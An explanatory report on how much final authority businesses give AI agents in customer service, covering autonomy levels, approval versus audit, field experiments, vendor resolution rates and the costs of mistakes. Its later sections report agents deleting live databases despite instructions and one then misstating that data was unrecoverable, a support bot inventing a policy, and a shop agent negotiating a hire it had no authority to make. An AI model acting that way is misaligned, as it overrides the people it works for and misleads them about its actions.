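# How much authority businesses should give AI agents over customer-facing work

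## What it means to give an AI agent the final decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can change records, send messages or move money as well as write text. With the right tools, it can pay a refund, not just explain the refund policy as a chatbot does. Companies now use agents for such work in customer service, and some let an action take effect before any employee has looked at it. Whether that is wise depends on what the company gains, how much harm mistakes do, what the law requires and how often the agent is wrong. To weigh these, a company first needs to know exactly what authority it is giving the agent.

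An online retailer might let its AI agent answer questions about orders and products, change delivery addresses, issue refunds and close accounts. Errors in these tasks have considerably different consequences, even though a human clerk might do all four in a morning without thinking of them as different in kind. If the agent gives a wrong delivery date, the retailer may only need to apologize, but wrongly closing an account may erase years of order history.

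### From a customer's message to a changed record

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a small simulated retailer with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can call fifteen tools, which are small programs, and seven of them change the database. A policy written in plain English sets out what the agent may do and for whom. A second language model plays the customer.

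In one test case, a successful run ends with a customer returning a water bottle that cost $54.04. She writes that she wants to send it back, and the model reads her message together with the policy, a version of which appears in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). The policy requires the agent to identify her first, by e-mail address or by name and zip code, even if she has already given her customer number. To do this, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names a program and the values to feed into it. The retailer's software runs the program and passes the result back. Another call fetches the order. The model checks the order against the policy, which allows only one return per order, and only after delivery. It then lists the details of the return and asks the customer for an explicit yes. Once she agrees, the model calls the return tool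 with the order number, the item number and the payment method for the refund, and the order's status changes to "return requested". If the agent could not have handled her request, the policy would have required it to transfer her to a human.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same cycle in general terms: the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person.

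The model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out, so the model never accesses the database directly. A decision takes effect when the software runs the request. If the company wants to check a limit or ask an employee, for example, it has to do so before then.

The retailer's tools enforce some of its rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the program returns an error and makes no change. Other rules exist only in the written policy, and the company relies on the model to follow them. In the airline that Yao and colleagues built alongside the retailer, baggage allowances vary with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

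The requirement to get the customer's explicit yes is a written rule. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break it by issuing the return without asking and still leave the database in the correct final state. The customer's yes catches misunderstandings, such as the wrong bottle or the wrong card, but it doesn't protect the company against a refund she shouldn't get, because she wants the refund.

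### Ability, permission and approval

People who call an agent "autonomous" may mean that it is good at its job, has access to powerful tools, or can act without anyone's approval. A company can change any one of these without changing the others.

Ability means how well the agent performs, such as whether it reaches the right conclusion about a refund from a complaint and an order record. Permission depends on which tools the company has connected and what limits it has built into them. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) calls the resulting set of possible actions the agent's "action space" and observes that an agent without tools for acting can deceive its user but cannot itself do anything further. Approval means whether a person must accept a proposed action before the software runs it. Stein treats autonomy as a question of approval,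 which depends on how a company configures the system rather than on which tools the agent has.

The retailer's refunds show that a model's judgement, its tools and its freedom to act without approval can vary independently. The model may judge a $200 claim well but have no refund tool. It may have a refund tool that rejects anything above $50. Or it may have a refund tool with no limit, but each refund waits for an employee to approve it. A company could use the same model in all three arrangements. The worrying arrangement is a model with poor judgement that can issue refunds of any size without approval, and nothing in the technology prevents a company from setting this up.

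The central argument of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make independently of how capable the agent is. A developer can require a strong agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. The paper's example of a highly autonomous agent with little capability is one whose only tool is a calculator and which works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised.

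A better model therefore does not by itself give an agent more authority, or justify giving it more. It may be evidence in favour of doing so, but somebody still has to change the setting. New tools, however, can affect how much autonomy is appropriate. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy and lapse when the developer changes its tools, because a tool that can alter a database creates new occasions on which the agent ought to ask.

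### Authority over one kind of decision at a time

An agent has *final authority* over a decision when the decision takes effect without a person approving it first. Automated checks do not count as approval. If a retailer's software blocks refunds above $50, the agent still has final authority over a $40 refund, because no employee has to approve it. Under *prior approval*, a person must accept the proposed action before the software carries it out. *Later audit* means a person checks some or all of the actions after they take effect, and *escalation* means the agent stops and passes the case to a person.

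An AI agent can have final authority over a decision even if people audit it later, but not if they must approve it first. An audit's usefulness depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning the company can undo the effects on itself and on the customer with little expense or effort. An auditor who finds a wrong address on a parcel still in the warehouse can correct it, but one who finds it a week after delivery mainly learns about the agent.

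Escalation and prior approval both end with an employee looking at a case, but they differ in who picks the case. With prior approval, the company has decided in advance that every account closure, for example, waits for an employee. With escalation, someone or something has to recognise that a particular closure is unusual, and often the agent does this itself. The agent has final authority over every case it fails to escalate. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

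A company gives an agent authority over particular kinds of decisions, not over everything it does. Anthropic's products, for example, let a user set each action to always run, wait for approval or be blocked. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Here is one possible arrangement for the retailer, with invented limits.

| Decision | What the tool permits | Who decides | What happens afterwards |
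|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order | Reading that customer's records | The agent | A supervisor reads a sample of conversations |
| Change a delivery address | Orders still in the warehouse | The agent | An employee checks a sample of changes |
| Refund of $50 or less | Payment to the original card | The agent | An employee checks a sample of refunds |
| Refund above $50 | Payment to the original card | An employee, before the money moves | Accounts staff reconcile the totals |
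| Close an account | Preparing the closure | An employee, before the account closes | The customer receives a notice |

Both refund rows use the same tool and are separated by the amount, but the retailer could just as well have separated them by the age of the account, the number of recent claims or the reason for the refund. So whether the agent may issue refunds is too broad a question to have a good answer.

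Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, support drawing such lines by the properties of the task. They draw on the idea from organisation theory that no structure is best everywhere, and argue that oversight should vary with the task. They single out reversibility as a reason for stricter control, which they would apply to executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external e-mail, but not to drafting one. Even the first row of the table involves an irreversible action, because the retailer cannot unsend an answer, although it can usually tolerate a wrong one.

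Tomašev and colleagues also treat delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability together. A permission setting transfers only the authority. Who is accountable for a wrong refund is a separate, largely legal question.

### Five roles for the person

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who rank agents by the role left to the user. To show that an agent's level is a design choice, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, tools and request the same. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in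 the United States.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The user and agent draft a plan together, divide the tasks and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work directly.

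The user of a level 4 agent is an *approver*. Before the work starts, the user can specify which actions need approval. After that, the agent returns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires a signature. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it instead of asking for help.

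The scale needs one adjustment to fit customer service. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. At the retailer that is the customer, who has no authority over the retailer's money, so here the employee should be treated as the user instead. An operator is then a clerk who issues refunds personally while the agent suggests replies, and an observer is a manager looking at a dashboard of refunds already paid.

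The agent clearly has final authority starting at level 4. When people act as approvers, the agent has final authority over every action that the company did not put on the approval list. When they act as observers, it has final authority over everything. Levels 2 and 3 are less clear because the agent does some work without approval while a person stays closely involved in all of it. The retailer in the table is at level 4 overall, since large refunds wait for an employee's approval and difficult cases go to an employee. For a $20 refund, however, the staff are observers. Assigning a single level to the whole agent would hide the decisions that the company most needs to examine. Putting an action on the approval list also doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since an approver may sign without looking.

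The labels can mislead a reader who moves between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. Those labels describe the AI's role, while Feng's describe the person's.

Commercial products cover much of the range. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, 13 of which are platforms for businesses to build their own. Employees design an agent on such a platform step by step, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. In six of the 30 products, they found that an event such as an incoming e-mail could start the agent, which then ran without human involvement. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, requires approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically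 can run in the background without approval. A business could therefore give an agent the final decision while believing it had only automated the start of a task.

### How much autonomy businesses were granting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest set of figures. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from business customers and other developers using its models, and had Claude classify each one. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and customer service no more than a few per cent.

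These numbers suggest that people deploy agents cautiously. Anthropic calls them reassuring but adds that averages can hide risky deployments. The numbers show little about customer service, however. The data come from a single provider, which sells agents. Claude labeled the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations. The researchers saw each call in isolation, so they could not follow a case from complaint to refund. Agents that make many calls per task, such as coding agents, count for more in the sample than agents that need only a few. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real business.

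The 73% figure for human involvement is particularly weak for customer-facing work. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes found involvement where there was none, partly because many transcripts contain text from a person who is not steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. In customer service, the customer is such a person, so the 73% probably includes some conversations that no employee saw. The figure may also miss some human involvement, because a company may review actions in its own systems, where Anthropic cannot see.

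Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of its sample, about 8,000 calls, but the sample was mostly coding work, in which agents rarely e-mail customers. A retailer's customer-service agent spends most of its time doing so, so the 0.8% figure does not apply to it.

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight requires being able to intervene, but not necessarily approving each action. This is plausible for programming, where a person can test the code before releasing it. It applies less well to refunds,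 because an agent can issue one in a single action, and the money has gone by the time a supervisor thinks of interrupting.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About 40% served external customers, but interviewees said that even these usually assisted human experts, who verified the output. The respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks and events, so the percentages are a rough guide. A 2026 survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises and that about half of the projects are still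 at the pilot or proof-of-concept stage. "Verify" could mean approve beforehand or audit afterwards, and that difference is central for a company deciding whether an agent can issue refunds on its own.

Agents have meanwhile gained permission to do more. Stein classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and used downloads to estimate their use. Tools that act on the world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads do not show whether an agent called the tool or whether an employee had to approve the call. Software tools also dominate this count again.

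The newer evidence on approval concerns programming. At the time of the February study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that "auto mode" had become the default on three of its subscription plans. A later Anthropic report, on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, also covers only Claude Code. None of these sources measures how often companies let an agent refund a customer or close an account without an employee's prior approval.

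## What a business gains when the agent decides alone

Suppose an employee at the retailer needs ten minutes to handle a refund by herself. If a language model suggests replies while she types, she may need eight. If the agent runs the whole conversation, checks the order and prepares the refund, she may need one minute to review and approve it. If the agent issues the refund itself, she spends no time on it.

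These times are invented, but they show how much the gain depends on the comparison. An agent that decides alone saves ten minutes compared with an unaided employee, but one minute compared with an employee who only approves its proposals. The retailer can therefore save nine minutes while a person still decides. The only further gains from giving the agent final authority are the last minute and an end to the customer's wait for approval, which matters most at night, when there may be nobody to give it.

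Most of the careful research measures the step from ten minutes to eight. Companies that advertise their agents usually compare ten with zero.

### What assistance achieves

The best-known study of AI in customer support is by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, first circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They followed 5,179 support workers at a company that was introducing an AI assistant, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that workers with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour.

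Newer and less-skilled workers gained the most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. One explanation, which *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes as consistent with the study's evidence, is that the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. Experts would then gain little because the assistant would mostly suggest what they already do.

In that study, a person read each suggestion and decided what to do with it, so the 14% gain came from assistance. The model predates the 2023 working paper, and today's models are far better, so a current assistant might well achieve more. The study covered technical support for business customers, where conversations are long and complicated. There may be less to improve in handling a retailer's refunds.

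*Generative AI in Action* reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, in which an AI assistant helped workers who talk with customers. The assistant improved their conversations but did not help them solve more problems, and it disrupted the routines of the best performers. A company that measures only how fast or friendly its chats are could therefore overestimate the gain even from an AI that only assists workers.

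### Experiments in which the agent ran the conversation

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of final authority. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, its main shopping site, into two groups. Workers in one group handled every chat themselves. In the other group, an agent handled chats about standard problems, while each worker monitored those chats and handled the rest. The worker could take over at any time, and a monitoring program called her in when it detected trouble. Otherwise, the agent continued without waiting for her.

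On the standard chats, the average duration fell by 16.8%, and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same issue within seven days. Workers who had an agent received ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because they could give these more attention. But standard chats made up only 5.8% of the total. Across all chats, the duration fell by 3.2% and quality did not change measurably.

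The average time saved on standard chats was modest because the agent's failed attempts used up part of the time that its successes saved. In 35% of the chats that the agent took on, no person stepped in, and these were 64.6% shorter than similar chats in the other group. A person took over the remaining 65%, which then lasted longer than if a person had handled them from the start. They took 19% longer when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, and 41% longer when the monitoring program detected a frustrated customer. Frustrated customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to come back.

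The 64.6% figure probably makes the agent look better than it is. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but not the chats that the agent would finish, and easy chats are more likely to end without a takeover. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but these may not capture everything that makes a chat easy. Customers rated the chats the agent finished 0.86 points lower than the matched ones, although they came back no more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked the agent's manner rather than the outcome.

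Alibaba paid workers by the chat, including for standard chats the agent had handled, so shorter chats did not automatically save it money. To cut costs, it would have had to lower the rate per chat or get the same work done with fewer paid chats. The agent was a 2024 system, and a current one would presumably hand over fewer cases.

An agent can increase sales when customers would otherwise get no answer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retailer in which a chatbot answered shoppers' questions about products, promotions and delivery. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic notice that nobody was available, but made no statistically significant difference compared with human replies. This suggests that much of the benefit came from answering at all, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot sells as well as people do. Shoppers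 were asking for information before a purchase, so the results offer little evidence about refunds or account changes.

The gap between agents and people also depends on the task. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares five agents in live use with expert staff, based on how willing customers are to recommend the company after a contact. Four of the agents scored within about 1 to 10 percentage points of the experts. The fifth, which arranges instalment plans for customers with overdue loans, was 23.6 points behind, even after a redesign that had raised its score by 40 points. A company with similar results would have a reason to let agents handle some of the other conversations alone and keep employees on the debt cases.

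These experiments show that an agent can finish some cases quickly without more customers coming back. None of them compares an agent that acts alone with the same agent waiting for approval, so they don't show how much of that gain the company would keep if an employee approved each refund first.

### Klarna: two announcements and one policy

Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the company most often cited for replacing service staff with AI. It launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in February 2024. Klarna reported that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time employees (TechRadar, *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*). *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a case study by the software vendor Perspective AI, repeats Klarna's further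 claims that the assistant cut the time per case from eleven minutes to under two, reduced repeat inquiries by 25%, and was expected to add $40 million to profit in 2024.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had cut its human service too far, according to Perspective AI's summary of the interview. Klarna started hiring service staff again, which Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* treated as an admission that people often want to talk to a person. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski denied that the project had failed and insisted that Klarna was giving AI more service work.

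The two accounts are compatible, because a company can send more cases to the agent and still decide that it had too few people for the rest. Siemiatkowski has described a policy in which the assistant answers easy questions and human help becomes a "VIP experience", according to CX Dive. Klarna recruits some of the people who provide that help from among its own customers. These recruits can work when they like, much as Uber drivers do.

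The most recent figures are from November 2025, when Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of more than 850 employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). All of these numbers come from Klarna, and doing the work of 850 employees doesn't necessarily mean saving 850 salaries. Observer gives no period for the $60 million. Klarna's revenue for the quarter was $903 million, so even if it saved the whole sum within a year, the saving would be less than 2% of annual revenue at that pace. A real saving of this size can still be hard to find in a company's results. Klarna made a net loss of $95 million in the same quarter, which it attributed partly to a change in accounting.

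### Salesforce and its three resolution rates

Salesforce, a business software company, sells an AI agent called Agentforce and uses it on its own help site. The company has an obvious interest in reporting good results, but it has published enough figures to compare.

| Published | Conversations handled | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 1 million | About 85% |
| April 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
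| July 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |

The first row comes from Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* (2025) and the second from Salesforce (2026). The third is a Salesforce claim reported in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* (Carter, 2026), which warns that the claim has no stated period and no independent audit.

Salesforce did not explain the fall from 85% to 63%. If each rate covered all conversations up to that point, the agent would have resolved about 49% of the 1.6 million conversations between the first two reports, and then about 81% of the next 1.7 million. This could happen if, for example, Salesforce opened the agent to harder questions and then improved it, but a change in how Salesforce counts, or in the period each rate covers, seems at least as likely. Either way, another company could not use the three rates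 as a trend for planning.

Salesforce's statements about staff also need careful reading, because a smaller support team does not necessarily mean a lower wage bill for the company. In July 2025 Zachary Stauber, a senior director in the group that launched the agent, said that AI had not reduced his need for employees but had changed which people he hired. Later that year Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 and that AI handled roughly half of customer conversations, according to Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*. In its April 2026 account Salesforce described moving hundreds of support engineers into other roles and leaving some vacancies unfilled. Moving an engineer to the renewals team lowers the support department's costs and may be a good use of her time, but Salesforce still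 pays her salary.

### The bank that took back its job cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles because an AI voice bot had reduced its calls. The bank put the reduction at 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts*, where its members said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones.

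The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank dropped the cuts and confirmed its error to Information Age, which published *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank conceded its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the employees.

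The bank's own figure makes the decision look doubtful. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill an eight-hour shift only if each call took most of an hour. A bot that answers 2,000 calls also may not save the staff 2,000 calls, because some callers will ring again or ask for a person. The bank could have learned this by watching its queues for a few months before it announced the cuts.

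### Why resolution rate overstates success

Vendors usually advertise an agent by its resolution rate, the share of customer cases it closes without a person. Fin, a service agent that Salesforce agreed to buy in June 2026, has an average rate of 76%, according to Carter, and the Italian toll-payment company Telepass reports 87% with Agentforce. A case can close without the agent having solved the problem, so these rates are not the share of problems solved.

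When a session is counted as resolved, the customer may have given up. Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a human, and it counts a session as abandoned only if the customer leaves before asking a question. So if a customer asks about her refund, gets a useless answer and closes the window, the session counts as resolved. Salesforce separately tracks the cases in which the customer confirms that the agent solved the problem, which is a better measure.

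Zendesk, another vendor of customer-service software, has a stricter category for cases its agent handled. The category excludes any case with an attempt to reach a person, but Zendesk warns in its documentation that it can still include customers who left early or were unhappy with the answer.

At Alibaba, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and employees had handled nearly all of those chats. A company shouldn't count a case as solved just because the chat has ended, and it has to hold its employees to the same standard before it concludes that the agent is worse.

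The rate also depends on which conversations a vendor leaves out. According to Wonderchat, a competitor of Fin, a reporting change in June 2026 excluded conversations that Fin had no chance to answer, which raised its resolution rate but not the number of cases it resolved. Vendors may have good reasons to leave these conversations out, but a company has to count every customer who contacts it to work out how many employees it still needs.

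An agent also attracts questions that would never have reached an employee. Bernard Slowey, who runs digital support at Salesforce, said that customers ask the agent things they might be embarrassed to ask a person. The company may be glad to answer these questions, but doing so saves employees no time. This may partly explain why Salesforce could report a resolution rate of about 85% when its support load fell by only 5%, according to the headline of VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load*. Stauber says his team paired the resolution rate with a second target, a lower total number of support cases. The second target matters more to a company that wants to reduce costs.

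Finally, a wrong decision can look like a successful resolution, because a customer who receives a refund she was not entitled to has no reason to complain or contact the business again.

### From a headline rate to the cost of a solved problem

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the retailer and its agent has a resolution rate of 70%. The retailer pays $2 per resolution, which is what Salesforce charges for its ready-made Help Agent, according to Carter. Salesforce waives the fee if the customer asks for a person or leaves negative feedback, but not if the customer leaves without saying anything. The other numbers are invented. An employee spends ten minutes on each case, which costs the retailer $6, and solves every case. Of the 700 customers whose cases the agent closes, 140 return within a week and need an employee's help, and another 70 give up.

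| | Taking the 70% at face value | Following the customers for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the agent solves | 700 | 490 |
| Cases employees handle | 300 | 440 |
| Agent's fees | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Employees' time | $1,800 | $2,640 |
| Total cost | $3,200 | $4,040 |
| Problems solved in the end | 1,000 | 930 |
| Cost per problem solved | $3.20 | $4.34 |

Without the agent, each solved problem would cost $6. The headline rate implies a saving of 47%, but the retailer saves 28%. It pays $2.86 rather than $2 for each problem the agent solves.

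The agent is still cheaper by a fair margin. With 70 customers giving up, about 400 of the 700 would have to return before the saving disappeared, and by then the agent would be solving only a third of the cases it closed. A business can therefore save money with a rather poor agent, as long as a failure costs no more than another conversation. This calculation leaves out wrong refunds and customers the agent drives away, either of which would make a failure cost more than that.

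The saving depends more on how many customers ask the agent questions they would never have taken to an employee. If 200 of the 1,000 customers did so, the retailer would have spent $4,800 without the agent instead of $6,000. Its saving falls from $1,960 to $760, although it has helped people it would not have helped before.

The comparison so far is with employees who do everything themselves. The retailer could instead let the agent do the work and have an employee approve each refund, which takes one minute and costs 60 cents at the same wage. Removing that step saves the 60 cents and the customer's wait, but the retailer then bears any losses the employee's check would have prevented.

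### Why more agents have not meant more reported profit

If agents saved companies a lot of money, the savings should eventually appear in their earnings. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said that their company was scaling AI agents in at least one department, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39% the year before (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

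The two figures describe different groups, so they cannot show that agents are unprofitable. The 40% covers only large companies, and at smaller ones the share stayed at 22%. Large companies supplied a little over a third of the answers, so their 13-point rise amounts to fewer than five points across the whole sample. Some of these companies will already have reported a contribution from other kinds of AI. Even if every new deployment had been profitable, the overall share reporting a contribution could therefore have risen only slightly.

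The survey also isn't mainly about customer service, since it counts a company as scaling agents if it does so in any department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any single department, followed by knowledge management and software engineering.

Among respondents whose companies use AI in service operations, about 38% reported lower costs there over the past year, one of the highest shares for any department, though most of them put the reduction at 10% or less. These are respondents' own estimates, and they cover all AI, not just agents. Still, the result fits the Klarna figures, since a modest saving in one department may be too small to notice in the whole company's earnings.

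The cost of running AI could also be using up the savings. One respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, though only about one in ten said that costs had held back agents. Michael Chui of McKinsey says the price per unit of text has fallen, but companies are using so much more of it that their bills have grown. He is referring mainly to programming and complex reasoning. Running costs may therefore explain some disappointing results in software departments, but they are a less convincing explanation for short service chats, where a vendor will charge $2 for a finished case.

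A better explanation is that companies have saved time without spending less on staff. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, while 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. If employees finish earlier and the company neither gives them other valuable work nor reduces their number, its earnings stay the same. Alibaba's pay per chat had this effect on a small scale. Commonwealth Bank had problems because it cut staff while their work still needed doing.

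The survey offers some support for this from the companies that gain most from AI. Only 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant, the same share as in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work passes through the company, compared with a quarter of the others. The group has only 92 respondents, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise. But its members were also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output, so any gains did not come from removing people everywhere.

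## Listing the agent's decisions and what a mistake would cost

Having an employee approve each refund costs the retailer 60 cents. To judge whether the check is worth that, the retailer has to know how much wrong refunds would cost without it. It has to make the same comparison for every other decision it might hand over, so it first needs a list of what the agent can decide.

### What belongs on the list

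Patel, in *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, recommends starting by asking which commitments to customers the agent could create, change or reverse. Companies often start instead with the systems they want to connect, such as the order database and the payment service. But cancelling an order takes back a sale and reading it doesn't, even though both may involve the same database.

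The retailer can list what a customer could gain or lose through each of the agent's tools. The list usually has more entries than there are tools. A tool called "update customer details", for instance, might change the phone number, the default delivery address and the e-mail address that receives password resets. Each change is a separate decision, and a wrong e-mail address can do far more harm than a wrong phone number.

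An agent can make some commitments just by sending a chat message, so a list of its decisions drawn up from its tools would miss them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. An employee asked the agent to fix a price now for a large amount of onions in January. The agent and a second AI agent that supervised it were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On another occasion, the agent began negotiating over chat to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

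Refusals belong on the list too. If the agent turns down a valid return, the customer loses the price of her water bottle, but a log of changes won't show the mistake because no record changed. Inaction can also cost the company money. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase of the experiment, in which someone offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

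For each entry, the retailer then asks whether it can undo a mistake, how large the loss would be, how soon anyone would notice, who would bear the loss, and whether the same mistake could repeat across many cases.

### Whether the company can undo the mistake

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could change his live database as well as his code. Lemkin reported that it deleted the database after he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he restored it from an earlier version.

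In 2026 a coding agent from another company, Cursor, deleted a business's database despite rules against destructive actions, according to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026). Both agents had instructions that forbade what they did, but their tools still allowed them to do it.

Neither agent was serving customers, but a service agent that closes accounts may also delete records. Lemkin got his data back because an earlier version existed and he tried to restore it. Whether a mistake is reversible depends on the company's systems as much as on the action. An employee at the retailer can reopen a closed account in a minute if the system only hides it for 60 days, but nobody can recover the order history if closing the account erases it. The retailer can find out which happens by closing a test account and trying to recover it. It shouldn't ask the agent, which may say a closure can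 be undone when it can't, or that it can't when it can.

Reversing the record also isn't always enough. If the retailer restores last night's copy of its database, it loses today's orders. The retailer can in principle reverse a refund by asking for the money back, but few retailers would pursue a customer for $40, and she might shop elsewhere if they did. The retailer should rate a small refund as irreversible and tolerate it because the amount is small.

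### How large the loss can become

An agent's wrong answer can be expensive even when it moves no money and changes no records, as Cursor learned in April 2025. Its software had started logging customers out when they switched between devices. Fortune reported that customers who wrote to support received an e-mail from "Sam", an AI bot, saying this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. According to eWeek, the bot had told a customer that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature.

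Customers discussed the e-mail on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell had to deny the policy publicly. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* reports that the company traced the logouts to a software bug that affected slow connections, announced refunds and began labelling replies written by AI. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* treats the cancellations as reported rather than confirmed, so the loss is hard to estimate.

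The bot did its damage with only the ability to send e-mail. It told people that the product they were paying for was worse than they had thought, and they acted on that. Hardly anyone would have cared if it had given a wrong date for a software update. "Answer a question" is therefore too broad an entry for the list. The retailer would do better to separate questions about where a parcel is from questions about what customers are entitled to, especially since a company may have to honour what its bot promises, as Air Canada did.

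For each decision, it helps to write down an ordinary mistake and the worst plausible one. A wrong refund might typically cost $30, and can never cost more than $50 if the tool rejects larger amounts. A wrong delivery address might typically send a $60 parcel to the customer's old flat, but it could send a $1,500 laptop to a thief. No tool limits how much a wrong answer to a customer can cost.

### Who notices, and who pays

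Customers exposed Cursor's invented policy within days because it hurt them. Mistakes in the customer's favour can last much longer. ITWeb describes a hypothetical case in which an agent pays a refund within seconds. Everyone is satisfied until the finance department discovers that the purchase was outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item.

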